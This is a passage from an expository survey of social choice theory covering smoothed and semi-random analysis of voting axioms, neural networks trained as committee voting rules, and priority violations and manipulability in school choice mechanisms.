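where voter *i*'s ranking comes from πᵢ, independently of everyone else's. For participation, a profile counts as a violation if any voter there would gain by staying at home.

The theorems require every distribution in Π to give every ranking at least some fixed positive probability, so the adversary cannot make any ballot certain. They also require Π to be *closed*, meaning that it contains its own limits. Some of the results also require that the adversary can mix permitted distributions so that they average to uniform votes.

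A small example meets all three conditions. Suppose there are three options, and the adversary may assign each voter any one of six distributions. Each distribution gives a different ranking a probability of 25 per cent and the other five 15 per cent each. If the adversary uses all six equally, the rankings are equally likely on average.

Majority cycles are much more likely if an adversary can divide voters into camps. If all voters lean towards ABC, as in the earlier example, cycles are very rare in a large electorate. But an adversary can make a third of 9,999 voters lean towards ABC, a third towards BCA and a third towards CAB. Each majority in the cycle then has about 51.7 per cent support on average, and the probability of a cycle is above 99 per cent.

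Xia proved in 2020 that the probability of a cycle falls exponentially as the electorate grows if no mixture of the permitted distributions contains a cycle, even when a tied pair may count in either direction. Otherwise, the adversary can keep the probability above a fixed positive level in arbitrarily large electorates. Impartial culture belongs to the second case because every pair is tied on average.

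Xia's other result from 2020 concerns the conflict between treating voters alike, treating options alike and always naming one winner. If the adversary's choices can average out to a uniform distribution of votes, breaking ties alphabetically in a scoring rule such as plurality or Borda produces violations with probability at least of order 1/√*n* (a constant times 1/√*n*). With four options, the best possible rate is far lower, of order 1/*n*⁶. Going from 100 voters to 10,000 reduces 1/√*n* by a factor of ten and 1/*n*⁶ by a factor of a trillion.

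The exponent comes from the number of coincidences that the conflict requires. With four options, the conflict is most likely to arise when exchanging A with B and C with D leaves the number of voters for each ranking unchanged. This exchange groups the 24 rankings into 12 pairs, and the two rankings in each pair must have equally many voters. Each of these equalities has probability about 1/√*n*, so all twelve together have probability about 1/*n*⁶.

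Xia also found a simple way to break ties that reaches this rate when the number of options is even. It ignores any ranking that has exactly as many voters as some other ranking, then uses the most common remaining ranking to break the tie. This method uses only the counts of ballots, so it favours no voter and no option. If every ranking has the same count as some other ranking, an arbitrary tie-break is still needed.

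### Violation rates by rule

In *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms*, Xia (2021) applied the same analysis separately to the Condorcet criterion and participation. The table gives the theoretical violation rates under impartial culture and the rates in 315 recorded profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data.

| Rule | Condorcet criterion, theory | Condorcet criterion, PrefLib | Participation, theory | Participation, PrefLib |
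|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Does not vanish | 3.2% | Never violated | 0% |
| Borda | Does not vanish | 7.6% | Never violated | 0% |
| Veto | Does not vanish | 25.8% | Never violated | 0% |
| Single transferable vote | Does not vanish | 0.3% | Order 1/√*n* | 0.3% |
| Black | Never violated | 0% | Order 1/√*n* | 0.6% |
| Copeland | Never violated | 0% | Order 1/√*n* | 0.3% |
| Maximin, Schulze, ranked pairs | Never violated | 0% | Order 1/√*n* | 0% |

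A rate of 0.3 per cent is a single profile out of 315, so the data cannot distinguish between the last four rows. They do support Xia's main conclusion, that violations of the Condorcet criterion are a bigger concern than violations of participation. Someone who gives the two axioms equal weight should prefer a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, at least in a large electorate with roughly uniform votes. The same is true for any other fixed weights, although the electorate may have to be very large if the Condorcet criterion gets little weight.

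An adversary can make plurality do much worse than it does under impartial culture. With the six distributions above and 100,000 voters, the adversary can make 42,000 voters lean towards ABC, 30,000 towards BAC and 28,000 towards CBA. On average, A then gets 34.2 per cent of first places, B gets 33.0 and C gets 32.8, so plurality elects A. But 50.8 per cent of voters prefer B to A, and an even larger share prefer B to C. In over 99.9 per cent of such elections, B is the Condorcet winner and loses. The rate is only 3.2 per cent in the PrefLib data, where no adversary arranges the voters. The semi-random score is much more cautious because it describes what a designer can guarantee even against an adversary.

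The single transferable vote fails for a different reason. It can eliminate a Condorcet winner early for having the fewest first places, even when every voter ranks that candidate second. Baldwin's rule never eliminates a Condorcet winner, because it removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, and a Condorcet winner's score is always above average.

In *The Semi-Random Satisfaction of Voting Axioms*, the published version of the same paper, Xia places these results on a scale of seven levels. The scale applies when linear inequalities in the numbers of voters holding each ranking can describe where a rule satisfies an axiom, as they can for the Condorcet criterion and participation under every rule in the table. The worst-case probability of satisfaction is then exactly 0 or 1, approaches either of them exponentially or polynomially, or stays strictly between them. The scale ignores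 constants, so two rules on the same level may still differ a great deal for a given number of voters.

### Why no rule can do better

Since several Condorcet rules violate participation at a rate of order 1/√*n*, one might hope to design another with a rate of 1/*n*, or one that falls exponentially. Xia (2021), in *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion*, proved that there is no such rule. The theorem covers groups of voters who stay at home together. For four or more options, at least 12 voters and any group size *B* from 1 to √*n*, the adversary can ensure that

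P(the rule violates the Condorcet criterion, or some group of at most *B* voters gains by abstaining) ≥ *c* × *B*/√*n*

The constant *c* depends on the number of options and on Π, but not on *n*, *B* or the rule. The bound also holds under impartial culture, where the adversary has no choice.

Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze attain this rate for single voters, so no rule can improve on them there by more than a constant factor. Scoring rules and the single transferable vote are much worse on the two axioms together, because their violations of the Condorcet criterion do not become rarer as the electorate grows.

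The square root comes from near-ties. If 10,000 voters decide between two options by tossing fair coins, the margin is typically around 100 votes, which is √*n*. The probability is 0.8 per cent for an exact tie, 8.8 per cent for a margin of at most 10 votes, and 69 per cent for a margin of at most 100. One voter can change a result only when it is almost exactly tied, and a group of ten has roughly ten times as many chances to do so. A group of about √*n* members can change the result in a large share of elections, however many people vote, so the theorem covers groups only up to about that size.

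Near-ties explain why a well-designed rule can keep the violation rate down to order 1/√*n*. To show that every rule's violation rate is at least of that order, Xia extended the worst-case proof from one profile to a large share of random profiles. The worst-case proof starts from a profile with particular majority margins, and Xia multiplied those margins by √*n*, making them about as large as the margins that random votes produce.

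Because the number of voters must now stay fixed, groups of *B* voters reverse their rankings instead of joining or leaving. If such a reversal changes the winner to one those voters preferred under their original ranking, the next step is to consider who would have won had they abstained.

- If they originally preferred that result to the old winner, they gain by abstaining before the reversal.
- If not, it is no better than the old winner by their original ranking, so it is worse than the new one. By the reversed ranking it is better than the new winner, so voters who truly hold that ranking gain by abstaining.

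Either way, one of the two profiles violates participation for groups of size *B*. With four options, the branches of the enlarged proof pass through about 20√*n*/*B* profiles, and the rule must violate one of the two axioms in at least one of them. With 10,000 voters and *B* = 1, that means at least one violation among 2,001 profiles. Xia showed that these collections of profiles do not all share the same few violations. Violations therefore make up a share of order *B*/√*n* of the profiles close to an even split, and the probability that random votes produce such a profile does not shrink as *n* grows.

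The same method applies to three other axioms that conflict with the Condorcet criterion. One is *half-way monotonicity*, which requires that no voter gain by submitting their ranking upside down. Dominik Peters proved in *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* (2017) that the two conflict for every odd number of voters from 15 up and every even number from 24 up. The others are Maskin monotonicity and strategy-proofness, which conflict with the criterion even when there are only three options. For rules that satisfy the Condorcet criterion, Xia's bound on manipulation is far stronger than Mossel and Rácz's, which falls with the 67th power of the number of voters.

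### Rare violations and their cost

Xia points out that although the probability of a violation falls to zero, the harm from each violation may grow faster than the probability falls. If every violation leads to a new election, at a cost proportional to *n*, the expected cost is proportional to *n* × 1/√*n* = √*n*, which grows without limit.

In a more extreme case, everyone complains about the violation on social media, and everyone suffers a small loss from each complaint they see. A violation then causes *n*² losses, and the expected total loss is proportional to *n*^1.5. The table sets the probability of a violation at exactly 1/√*n* and each loss at €1.

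| Voters | Probability of a violation | Expected cost of new elections | Per voter | Expected cost of complaints | Per voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | €10 | €0.10 | €1,000 | €10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | €100 | €0.01 | €1 million | €100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | €1,000 | €0.001 | €1 billion | €1,000 |

The argument is sound, but its force depends on which burden is realistic. The total expected cost of new elections rises, but the cost per voter falls, so a public authority that budgets per head would not worry about it. The burden per voter rises only in the complaints example, which assumes that a million people each read a million complaints. A no-show violation also seems unlikely to trigger a new election, since nobody notices one without examining the ballots. The argument applies better to visible, contested violations, such as the defeat of a Condorcet winner, which the best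 rules avoid altogether.

If violations at the rate 1/√*n* do too much harm, the theorem implies that looking for a better voting rule won't help much. A designer has to make each violation less harmful or give up one of the axioms.

### Which axioms random noise makes safe

In *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) looked for a general reason why noise removes some violations and leaves others. In their slightly narrower model, the adversary chooses a complete profile, and noise then alters each ballot independently. They call an axiom "smoothed-satisfied" by a rule if the probability of a violation tends to zero as the electorate grows, whatever profile the adversary chose. They call it "smoothed-violated" if the adversary can choose a profile for which that probability tends to one when the noise is small enough. The table shortens these terms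 to "safe" and "unsafe".

| Axiom | Plurality | Borda and veto | Maximin, Kemeny and Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elect a Condorcet winner | Unsafe | Unsafe | Always satisfied |
| Elect an option that most voters rank first | Always satisfied | Unsafe | Always satisfied |
| Elect an option that wins in every part of a divided electorate | Always satisfied | Always satisfied | Unsafe |
| IIA | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
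| No small group changes the result | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Kemeny's rule elects the top option of the ranking that agrees with voters on the most pairs. In the last row, a group is "small" if its size grows more slowly than √*n*. If such a group cannot change the result, it cannot gain by misreporting or abstaining, so strategy-proofness and participation are not violated either.

The difference is geometric. With three options, each profile corresponds to a point in space whose coordinates are the shares of voters who hold each of the six rankings. Noise in a large electorate moves the point to a predictable place, give or take a distance of about 1/√*n*. The adversary does best by finding a region made up entirely of violations and choosing a profile far enough inside it that noise can't move the point out. Plurality has such a region for the Condorcet criterion, and it contains the profile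 used earlier to compare plurality with Borda. In that profile, plurality elects A with 42 per cent of first places although B is the Condorcet winner, and moderate changes to the shares don't change either result.

Violations of participation have no such region. One voter can affect the result only if two options are almost tied at some stage of the count, and exact ties form a *hyperplane*, a flat boundary with no thickness. Violations lie within a distance of about 1/*n* of such boundaries. Even if the adversary chooses a profile exactly on a boundary, noise spreads the possible profiles over a distance of about 1/√*n*, so only a share of about 1/√*n* of them land close enough to violate participation.

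A designer can use this contrast as a quick test that needs no probability theory. If a violation at one profile persists after a small change in every ranking's share of the vote, a large electorate does not protect against it.

Flanigan and colleagues found that noise resolves the conflict in Arrow's theorem with high probability, but only for a trivial reason to do with how Arrow defined a dictator. They proposed a slightly stronger version of the theorem and left open whether noise resolves the conflict in that version.

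### How much noise, and how many voters

"Safe" describes a limit as the number of voters grows, and the electorate needed to approach it can be enormous. The general bounds of Flanigan and colleagues depend on the smallest probability that noise gives to any change of ranking. If this probability falls by a factor of ten, the number of voters must rise by a factor of a thousand to keep the same guarantee. Under realistic noise the probability is very small, because a person who misjudges two similar candidates will hardly ever reverse their whole ranking. In the Mallows model with φ = 0.5, going from four options to five makes a complete reversal 31 times less likely, so the required electorate grows by a factor of about 30,000 for this reason alone.

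Flanigan and colleagues therefore studied strategy-proofness and the requirement of a single winner directly under Mallows noise. The number of voters needed grows only polynomially with the number of options for plurality and Borda, but exponentially for maximin and veto. Veto needs so many because, if everyone ranks A and B in the top two places, neither has any last places, and they stay tied until noise moves one of them to the bottom of some ballot. With ten options, this takes at least eight swaps of neighbours on one ballot. Borda's scores change with every swap, so a little noise is enough to break the tie. Maximin has the best possible rate against the no-show paradox when the number of options is fixed and noise has a minimum strength, but its exponential growth for these other two axioms is a reason not to assume that a moderate electorate is enough.

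Xia's constant *c* is also unknown, and it may depend exponentially on the number of options. A designer therefore cannot use the theorem to determine whether the unavoidable violation rate in an election with 10,000 voters is closer to 1 per cent or to one in a billion. Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze could also differ widely in practice, since a rule with a rate of 5/√*n* is optimal in the same sense as one with a rate of 0.1/√*n*.

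*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) applies the method to welfare instead of axioms. It studies how much total benefit a rule can lose because ballots record only rankings. The adversary chooses how much each voter values each candidate, and noise then affects the rankings that voters submit. The paper measures the loss against the original values, so it treats the noise as an error in expressing preferences. Xia treats the noise as part of the preferences by testing axioms on the noisy ballots.

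All of Xia's bounds assume that chance affects each voter separately. The adversary may coordinate how voters lean, but the model excludes unpredictable shocks that move many voters in the same direction, such as a scandal on the eve of the election. Such shocks can make near-ties much rarer. Suppose that, before 10,000 people vote, events set everyone's chance of preferring A to B at a single random value between 40 and 60 per cent. The probability of an exact tie is then about 0.05 per cent instead of 0.8, and it falls in proportion to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. The lower bound on violations therefore depends on independence, and a rule could violate the axioms less often when voters' preferences shift together.

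## Electing committees: measured violation rates and rules learned to lower them

Xia's theorems concern a conflict between two axioms in elections with one winner. Committee elections involve more conflicts, because people want a council or board to have popular members and also to give minorities a voice. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) measured how often 14 existing rules violate 13 axioms for committees. They then trained neural networks, which are functions with many numbers that a computer adjusts using examples, to violate the same axioms less often.

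### The axiom violation rate

All 13 axioms are punctual, so a computer can check them from one profile and the committee that a rule elects there. The *axiom violation rate* of a rule is

(violations found) / (number of axioms × number of profiles)

With 13 axioms, a rate of 2 per cent means roughly one violation for every four profiles.

Suppose ten voters fill five seats from ten candidates, A1 to A5 and B1 to B5. Six voters rank B1 to B5 in order, then A1 to A5. The other four rank A1 to A5 in order, then B1 to B5. Each voter approves their top five, which is how Caiata and colleagues turn rankings into approvals. One possible committee is B1 to B5, and another is A1, A2, B1, B2 and B3. Five of the axioms apply as follows.

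- **Condorcet committee.** If there is a committee whose every member beats every outsider head to head, it must win. Here that is the all-B committee, so the mixed one violates the axiom.
- **Dummett's condition.** With *k* seats, if a fraction ℓ/*k* of the voters put the same ℓ candidates on top, all ℓ must win seats. Four voters out of ten are entitled to two seats out of five, so A1 and A2 must win. The all-B committee violates this.
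- **Local stability.** No group of at least a fraction 1/*k* of the voters (here two people) may prefer one outsider to every member. Four voters prefer A1 to all five B candidates, so the all-B committee is unstable.
- **Justified representation.** If a group of that size all approve of some candidate, at least one person in the group must approve of some member. The all-B committee fails, because none of the four approves of any member.
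- **The core.** A group's share of the voters entitles it to the same share of the seats. The committee is outside the core if the group can name that many candidates, or fewer, and everyone in it approves of more of them than of the committee's members. The four voters can name A1 and A2, so the all-B committee is outside the core.

No committee satisfies both the Condorcet axiom and Dummett's condition at this profile, which is a simpler version of one in the paper. The all-B committee violates six of the 13 axioms (46 per cent), and the mixed committee violates two (15 per cent). But the six violations overlap heavily. Every committee in the core satisfies a stronger form of justified representation, which implies the ordinary form, so neglecting the four voters counts as three violations on those axioms alone. A scoring method can correct for this repeated counting, but a plain average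 does not.

Some profiles have no locally stable committee. Suppose six voters fill three seats from six candidates. Three voters rank A, B and C above the rest, in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. The other three rank D, E and F above the rest, in the orders DEF, EFD and FDE. Any committee includes at most one member from one of the two trios. If A is the only member from the first trio, the BCA and CAB voters both prefer C to everyone on the committee, and two voters are enough to make it unstable. The same argument works for any other candidate, because the preferences within each trio form a majority cycle.

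### Results for existing rules

Caiata and colleagues simulated elections with 50 voters, five to seven candidates and every committee size smaller than the number of candidates. They used 16 preference models and a mixture of all 16, ranging from impartial culture to a model in which everyone casts the same ballot. For each combination, they tested the rules on 25,000 profiles.

The table gives violation rates with seven candidates, averaged over preference models and committee sizes. Bloc voting elects the candidates with the most approvals. Proportional approval voting gives a committee one point for the first member a voter approves of, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on. Chamberlin–Courant maximises the number of voters who approve of at least one member. "Best possible" and "worst possible" are the committees with the fewest and the most violations in total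 at each profile.

| Rule | Average, 13 axioms | Condorcet committee | Dummett's condition | Local stability | Justified representation | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.9% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Learned network | 1.7% | 1.5% | 6.1% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Borda | 2.1% | 12.5% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bloc | 3.9% | 25.4% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
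| Proportional approval | 4.3% | 30.8% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Single transferable vote | 4.8% | 44.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 19.5% | 75.6% | 30.8% | 30.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Random committee | 23.7% | 84.5% | 32.6% | 41.9% | 4.9% | 13.4% |
| Worst possible | 44.0% | 91.9% | 55.5% | 78.7% | 23.4% | 38.1% |

The single transferable vote's average violation rate is more than twice Borda's, but about 70 per cent of its violations come from one axiom, the Condorcet committee, which it violates at 44 per cent of profiles. It never violates Dummett's condition, as earlier theorists had proved. A sizeable minority that distrusts the majority may care far more about this guarantee than about the average. The majority in the ten-voter example would disagree, because the guarantee makes them lose two seats.

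In these simulations, the single transferable vote elects a locally stable committee at 99.9 per cent of profiles. Such a committee therefore exists at least that often, and the impossibility of guaranteeing one seldom matters here. The "best possible" committees violate local stability at 5.9 per cent of profiles, because violating it sometimes avoids more violations of other axioms.

Borda, which is not designed for proportionality, almost never violates justified representation or the core. This is weaker evidence in Borda's favour than it seems, because even a random committee provides justified representation at 95 per cent of profiles. With seven candidates and four or more seats, no committee can violate it, because each voter approves of at least four candidates and at most three are left off.

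The same arithmetic explains much of Chamberlin–Courant's poor result. With four or more seats, every voter approves of at least one member of every committee, so all committees tie and alphabetical order picks the winner. Breaking ties by counting the voters who approve of two members, then three, and so on lowers the average violation rate from 19.5 to 6.1 per cent. Tie-breaking therefore accounts for most of the difference between Chamberlin–Courant and the better rules.

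### Why structure raises the rates

Most rules have higher violation rates when voters' preferences are highly structured. Many axioms apply only when a group of voters agree on something, and structured preferences produce more of these groups, so the higher rates don't mean that agreement makes the voters' decision harder. For example, with 50 voters and three seats, Dummett's condition protects a candidate who has at least 17 first places. Under impartial culture with seven candidates, each averages about seven first places, and a candidate reaches 17 in fewer than 1 per cent of profiles, so nearly every committee satisfies the condition vacuously. If everyone casts the same ballot, the condition always applies.

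*Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2024) avoids this problem in single-winner elections by dividing the number of profiles that satisfy an axiom by the number where it applies. In committee elections, this correction would matter little for the Condorcet axiom, because a Condorcet committee exists in at least 92 per cent of profiles, but it could matter a lot for Dummett's condition.

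The details of a preference model can matter as much as its general type. Caiata and colleagues generated single-peaked preferences in two ways, and many rules often violate local stability under Conitzer's method but not under Walsh's. Conitzer's method spreads voters' favourites evenly along the scale, while Walsh's concentrates them near the middle. Evenly spread favourites probably leave more groups of voters at the ends of the scale for a committee to overlook.

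### A rule learned from examples

Caiata and colleagues trained the networks on 25,000 profiles. For each profile, a computer checked every possible committee and recorded the one with the fewest violations. The network takes three tables as input: which candidate of each pair has majority support, what share of voters prefer one to the other, and what share rank each candidate in each place. It gives every candidate a score, and the candidates with the highest scores win the seats. Training adjusts the network until its scores come close to the recorded committees. Each network works for any number of voters but only one number of candidates and one committee size. The main test used new profiles from the same preference model each network was trained on.

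The network's average violation rate of 1.7 per cent is lower than that of any existing rule in the comparison. Almost all of its advantage over Borda comes from the Condorcet axiom, and it violates Dummett's condition and local stability more often than Borda does. Averaged over the other twelve axioms, the rate is 1.3 per cent for Borda, 1.6 for the single transferable vote and 1.7 for the network. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the choice of axioms, though a network trained on only those twelve might do better.

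Caiata and colleagues also trained networks on just six axioms that together imply the other seven. These networks did worse, with an average violation rate of 3.8 per cent over all 13. Even on the six axioms, they averaged 6.9 per cent, compared with 2.8 for the networks trained on the full list. Overlapping axioms distort the score, but they seem to help training. A weaker axiom can guide the network at profiles where no committee satisfies the stronger ones.

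The networks did much worse on real preferences. Caiata and colleagues applied networks trained on the mixture of models to 22 PrefLib profiles with seven candidates, again for every committee size. The networks' average violation rate was 10.2 per cent, against 3.0 for Borda and 2.7 for the single transferable vote. Eleven of the 14 existing rules had lower rates than the networks, including one that elects the favourites of a single randomly chosen voter (9.1 per cent). Caiata and colleagues say that the networks generalise well, because random committees had a rate of 30.3 per cent, but a designer would have no reason to choose them over Borda. The sample is small, though the networks for five and six candidates also had violation rates several times higher than Borda's.

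With seven candidates there are at most 35 possible committees, so the exhaustive search that produced the training examples could serve as the voting rule, which would be simpler than using a network. It has the lowest possible violation rate, and officials could publish the list of axioms each committee violates. A network would save time in larger elections, but choosing ten members from 50 candidates allows about ten billion committees, too many to search for training examples.

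### Proofs and explanations

With a learned rule, unlike with Borda, voters usually can't recount an election by hand, and theorists usually can't prove what the rule will do at profiles nobody has tested. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list three related open problems: certifying that a learned rule satisfies an axiom beyond the profiles tested, making sure the rule still behaves well when the electorate changes, and extracting a description of it that people can debate.

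A network can closely imitate a voting rule and still fail to treat candidates equally. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained networks to imitate known single-winner rules, and one reproduced the plurality result at 95.4 per cent of profiles. But when they renamed the candidates in 50 random ways at each profile, its answers were consistent at only 80.5 per cent. The test is demanding, since one inconsistent answer in 50 counts as a violation, but plurality itself passes at every profile. Training on extra copies of profiles with the candidates renamed did not reliably help. Caiata and colleagues also renamed candidates at random in their training data, which stops the data from favouring particular names but doesn't prove that the network treats candidates alike.

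A designer can build some guarantees into the network instead. Hornischer and Terzopoulou averaged a network's output over every renaming of the candidates, which guarantees that all candidates are treated equally. They used at most five candidates, which have 120 renamings, but ten would have 3.6 million. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) uses a type of network whose structure treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, however many there are. No such design can satisfy every axiom. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained a network directly on axioms, it came close to the best known rules on average but satisfied a single-winner version of IIA at only 41 per cent of profiles.

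Caiata and colleagues accept that their networks are unsuitable where people need to understand and rely on the rule. For those cases they suggest optimising a simpler rule that gives a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, so that anyone can recount the votes. Starting from Borda, a computer search for three seats and seven candidates found 1, 0.77, 0.71, 0.24, 0.16, 0.08 and 0 points. The large drop after third place favours the three candidates each voter would put on the committee. On the mixture of models, this lowered the violation rate from 2.2 to 1.8 per cent.

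They also hope for theorems like those in *probably approximately correct* learning, which bound the error on new cases with a stated confidence. Such a bound is easy to obtain for a trained network. By a standard inequality, its average violation rate on 25,000 random profiles is within one percentage point of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence. But the bound holds only for new profiles from the same preference model, and the PrefLib result shows how much can change when the preferences come from another source.

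### Choosing among known rules

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) also adapts the rule to the electorate, but without a neural network. Its method chooses from a list of known rules, which in this study produce rankings. It splits the voters at random into two groups, applies each rule to both groups and counts the pairs of candidates that the two rankings order differently. After many splits, it picks the rule with the fewest such pairs on average. The people running the election can then explain both why they chose the rule and how it produced the result.

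If every rule on the list always ranks a Condorcet winner first, so does the combined procedure, however it chooses among them. The same holds for any punctual axiom, because the result at each profile comes from a rule that satisfies the axiom there. Relational axioms may not carry over, because a change in the ballots can also change which rule the method picks. Monotonicity, for example, requires that moving a candidate up on some ballots never lowers their position in the result. Berker and colleagues prove that a method for picking rules cannot always preserve monotonicity if it treats voters alike and responds symmetrically when everyone reverses their ballot.

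They then measured how often this happens by extending the axiom violation rate to relational axioms. In each test of monotonicity, they moved the first-ranked candidate up on a random 20 to 80 per cent of the ballots and checked whether that candidate still came first. They did this for simulated profiles with 100 voters and for 1,392 real elections. They also tested whether a rule picked for two separate electorates is still picked for the combined one. With ten or more candidates, each axiom was violated in fewer than 5 per cent of tests, except for monotonicity under impartial culture.

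These figures estimate how often a random change causes a violation. The share of profiles where at least one possible change would cause one may be much higher, as with random lies in the three-voter plurality election.

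## School choice: efficiency, stability and strategy-proofness

Unlike an election, which gives everyone the same result, school choice assigns each student a place. A rule for school choice uses the students' rankings of the schools and each school's *priorities*, an order of students that may depend on siblings, distance, test scores or a lottery. Districts would like the rule to be efficient, strategy-proof and *stable*. An assignment is stable if no student prefers another school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. In the second case, the student has *justified envy*. No rule is both efficient and stable at every profile.

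### Three rules on one instance

Three students apply to three schools with one seat each.

| Student | Ranking of schools | School | Priority order of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | a | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | a, b, c | b | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | a, b, c | c | 2, 1, 3 |

*Deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, makes every acceptance provisional until the end.

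1. Student 1 applies to b, and students 2 and 3 apply to a. School a keeps 3, who has higher priority there, and rejects 2.
2. Student 2 applies to b, which keeps 2 and rejects 1.
3. Student 1 applies to a, which keeps 1 and rejects 3.
4. Student 3 applies to b, which keeps 2, and then to c, which has a free seat.

Student 1 gets a, 2 gets b and 3 gets c. This is stable but inefficient, because students 1 and 2 would both gain by swapping schools, without affecting student 3. The swap would break stability, since student 3 prefers a to c and has priority over student 2 at a.

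Under *top trading cycles*, each student points to their favourite remaining school, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority. Whenever the pointing forms a cycle, every student in it gets the school they point to and leaves. Here student 1 points to b, b points to 2, 2 points to a, and a points to 1. Student 1 therefore gets b, 2 gets a, and 3 is left with c. The result is efficient, but 3 has justified envy of 2.

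*Immediate acceptance*, which Boston used until 2005, makes every acceptance final. It first gives each school's seats to students who ranked it first, then considers second choices for the remaining seats, and so on. In the first round, student 1 gets b and student 3 gets a. Student 2's second choice, b, is already full, so student 2 gets c despite having the highest priority at b. Student 2 would have got b by ranking it first.

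If the priorities stay fixed, the three students can submit 216 profiles. The table shows how many of these violate each axiom, assuming for the first two columns that everyone reports honestly.

| Rule | Inefficient | Unstable | Some student can gain by misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 8 (3.7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Top trading cycles | 0 | 24 (11.1%) | 0 |
| Immediate acceptance | 0 | 40 (18.5%) | 52 (24.1%) |

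Efficiency and stability conflict at only eight profiles, the ones where deferred acceptance produces an inefficient assignment. Every student likes that assignment at least as much as any other stable one, so if it is inefficient, all the other stable assignments are too. At 16 other profiles, an efficient and stable assignment exists but top trading cycles doesn't find it.

Switching from deferred acceptance to top trading cycles at the eight profiles where deferred acceptance is inefficient restores efficiency but loses strategy-proofness. Suppose student 1's true ranking is b, c, a and the others' rankings are as before. Deferred acceptance is then efficient and gives student 1 school c. If student 1 reports b, a, c instead, the profile becomes one of the eight, and top trading cycles gives student 1 school b.

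### Comparing priority violations by inclusion

This failure is an example of a general theorem. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency, Justified Envy, and Incentives in Priority-Based Matching*, compared rules by which students have justified envy, and at which schools, in each profile. If each school has one seat, no other efficient and strategy-proof rule removes some of the cases of justified envy under top trading cycles without adding new ones. Such a rule could still produce fewer cases in total, but some of them would be cases that top trading cycles avoids.

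If strategy-proofness is not required, Onur Kesten's *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* does better in this comparison. It finds students who displaced someone at a school and later lost that place. If they consent, it deletes the school from their list and runs deferred acceptance again. In the instance above, student 3 displaced 2 at a and then lost the seat to 1. With a deleted from 3's list, students 1 and 2 get their first choices and 3 still gets c. Kwon and Shorrer (2023) found that this rule has minimal justified envy by inclusion among all efficient rules, and that top trading cycles does not.

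The theorem about top trading cycles applies better to housing or organs than to schools, because it fails when a school has several seats. Suppose school *s* has two seats and gives priority to students 1, 2 and 3 in that order, while school *t* has one seat and the order 2, 3, 1. Students 1 and 3 prefer *t*, and student 2 prefers *s*. Top trading cycles lets 1 and 2 trade priorities, so 1 gets *t* although 3 has higher priority there. Student 2 didn't need the trade, having been guaranteed a seat at *s* already. Deferred acceptance gives *t* to 3, and with these priorities it is efficient whatever the students' preferences.

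Another inclusion-type result applies to schools that reserve seats for certain groups. Abdulkadiroğlu and Grigoryan showed in *Priority-based Assignment with Reserves and Quotas* that, within a general class of selection procedures, only the one that first considers all applicants for seats reserved for their own group minimises priority violations. Suppose a school has one open seat and one reserved for low-income students. The applicants, from highest to lowest priority, are Ana (low-income), Ben and Cleo (low-income). If the school fills the reserved seat first, it admits Ana and Ben. If it fills the open seat first, it admits Ana and Cleo, who has lower priority than Ben. A district can use the theorem to avoid such violations, but one that wants more low-income students might prefer to fill open seats first.

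### Manipulation in Chicago and England

In 2009, more than 14,000 students applied for 3,040 seats at nine selective high schools in Chicago. After they submitted their rankings, officials discovered that immediate acceptance was rejecting students with high test scores because of the order in which they had listed the schools. The district asked everyone to rank the schools again under a *serial dictatorship*, in which students choose in order of their test scores. But the new rule also considered only four choices per student, so students could still gain by misreporting their preferences. A student whose four favourite schools were all full by their turn would have done better to list a less popular one.

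In *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, Pathak and Sönmez (2013) used inclusion to compare how far rules depart from strategy-proofness. They called one rule *more manipulable* than another if it can be manipulated at every preference profile where the other can, and at some profiles where the other cannot. They proved that Chicago's old rule was more manipulable than its replacement. If students rank every school, the old rule is at least as manipulable as any rule that never denies a student their first choice while that school has a free seat or admits someone with a lower score. Chicago extended the list to six choices in 2010, which reduced manipulability further by the same standard.

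Chicago's officials could therefore conclude that the reforms would not raise the share of manipulable profiles, but not how much it would fall.

In 2007, England banned a rule called "first preference first". Under this rule, some schools moved everyone who had ranked them first ahead of everyone who had ranked them second, and so on, before the authority ran deferred acceptance. Immediate acceptance is the special case where all schools do this. Pathak and Sönmez claimed that switching to ordinary deferred acceptance, without changing the length of students' lists, always made a system less manipulable, but Bonkoungou and Nesterov (2021), in *Comparing school choice and college admissions mechanisms by their strategic accessibility*, found a counterexample with seven students and seven schools.

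In the counterexample, a student lies to take a seat from a second student, who then applies elsewhere. Under ordinary deferred acceptance, the second student displaces a third, who finds a free seat, so the lie succeeds. Under the old rule, the third student keeps their seat because they ranked that school first. The second student has to displace a fourth, who takes the original seat from the liar. Of the 62 reforms in England and Wales that Bonkoungou and Nesterov list, 55 are therefore not comparable by inclusion. The result still holds for the authorities where every school had favoured first preferences, and the Chicago results are unaffected.

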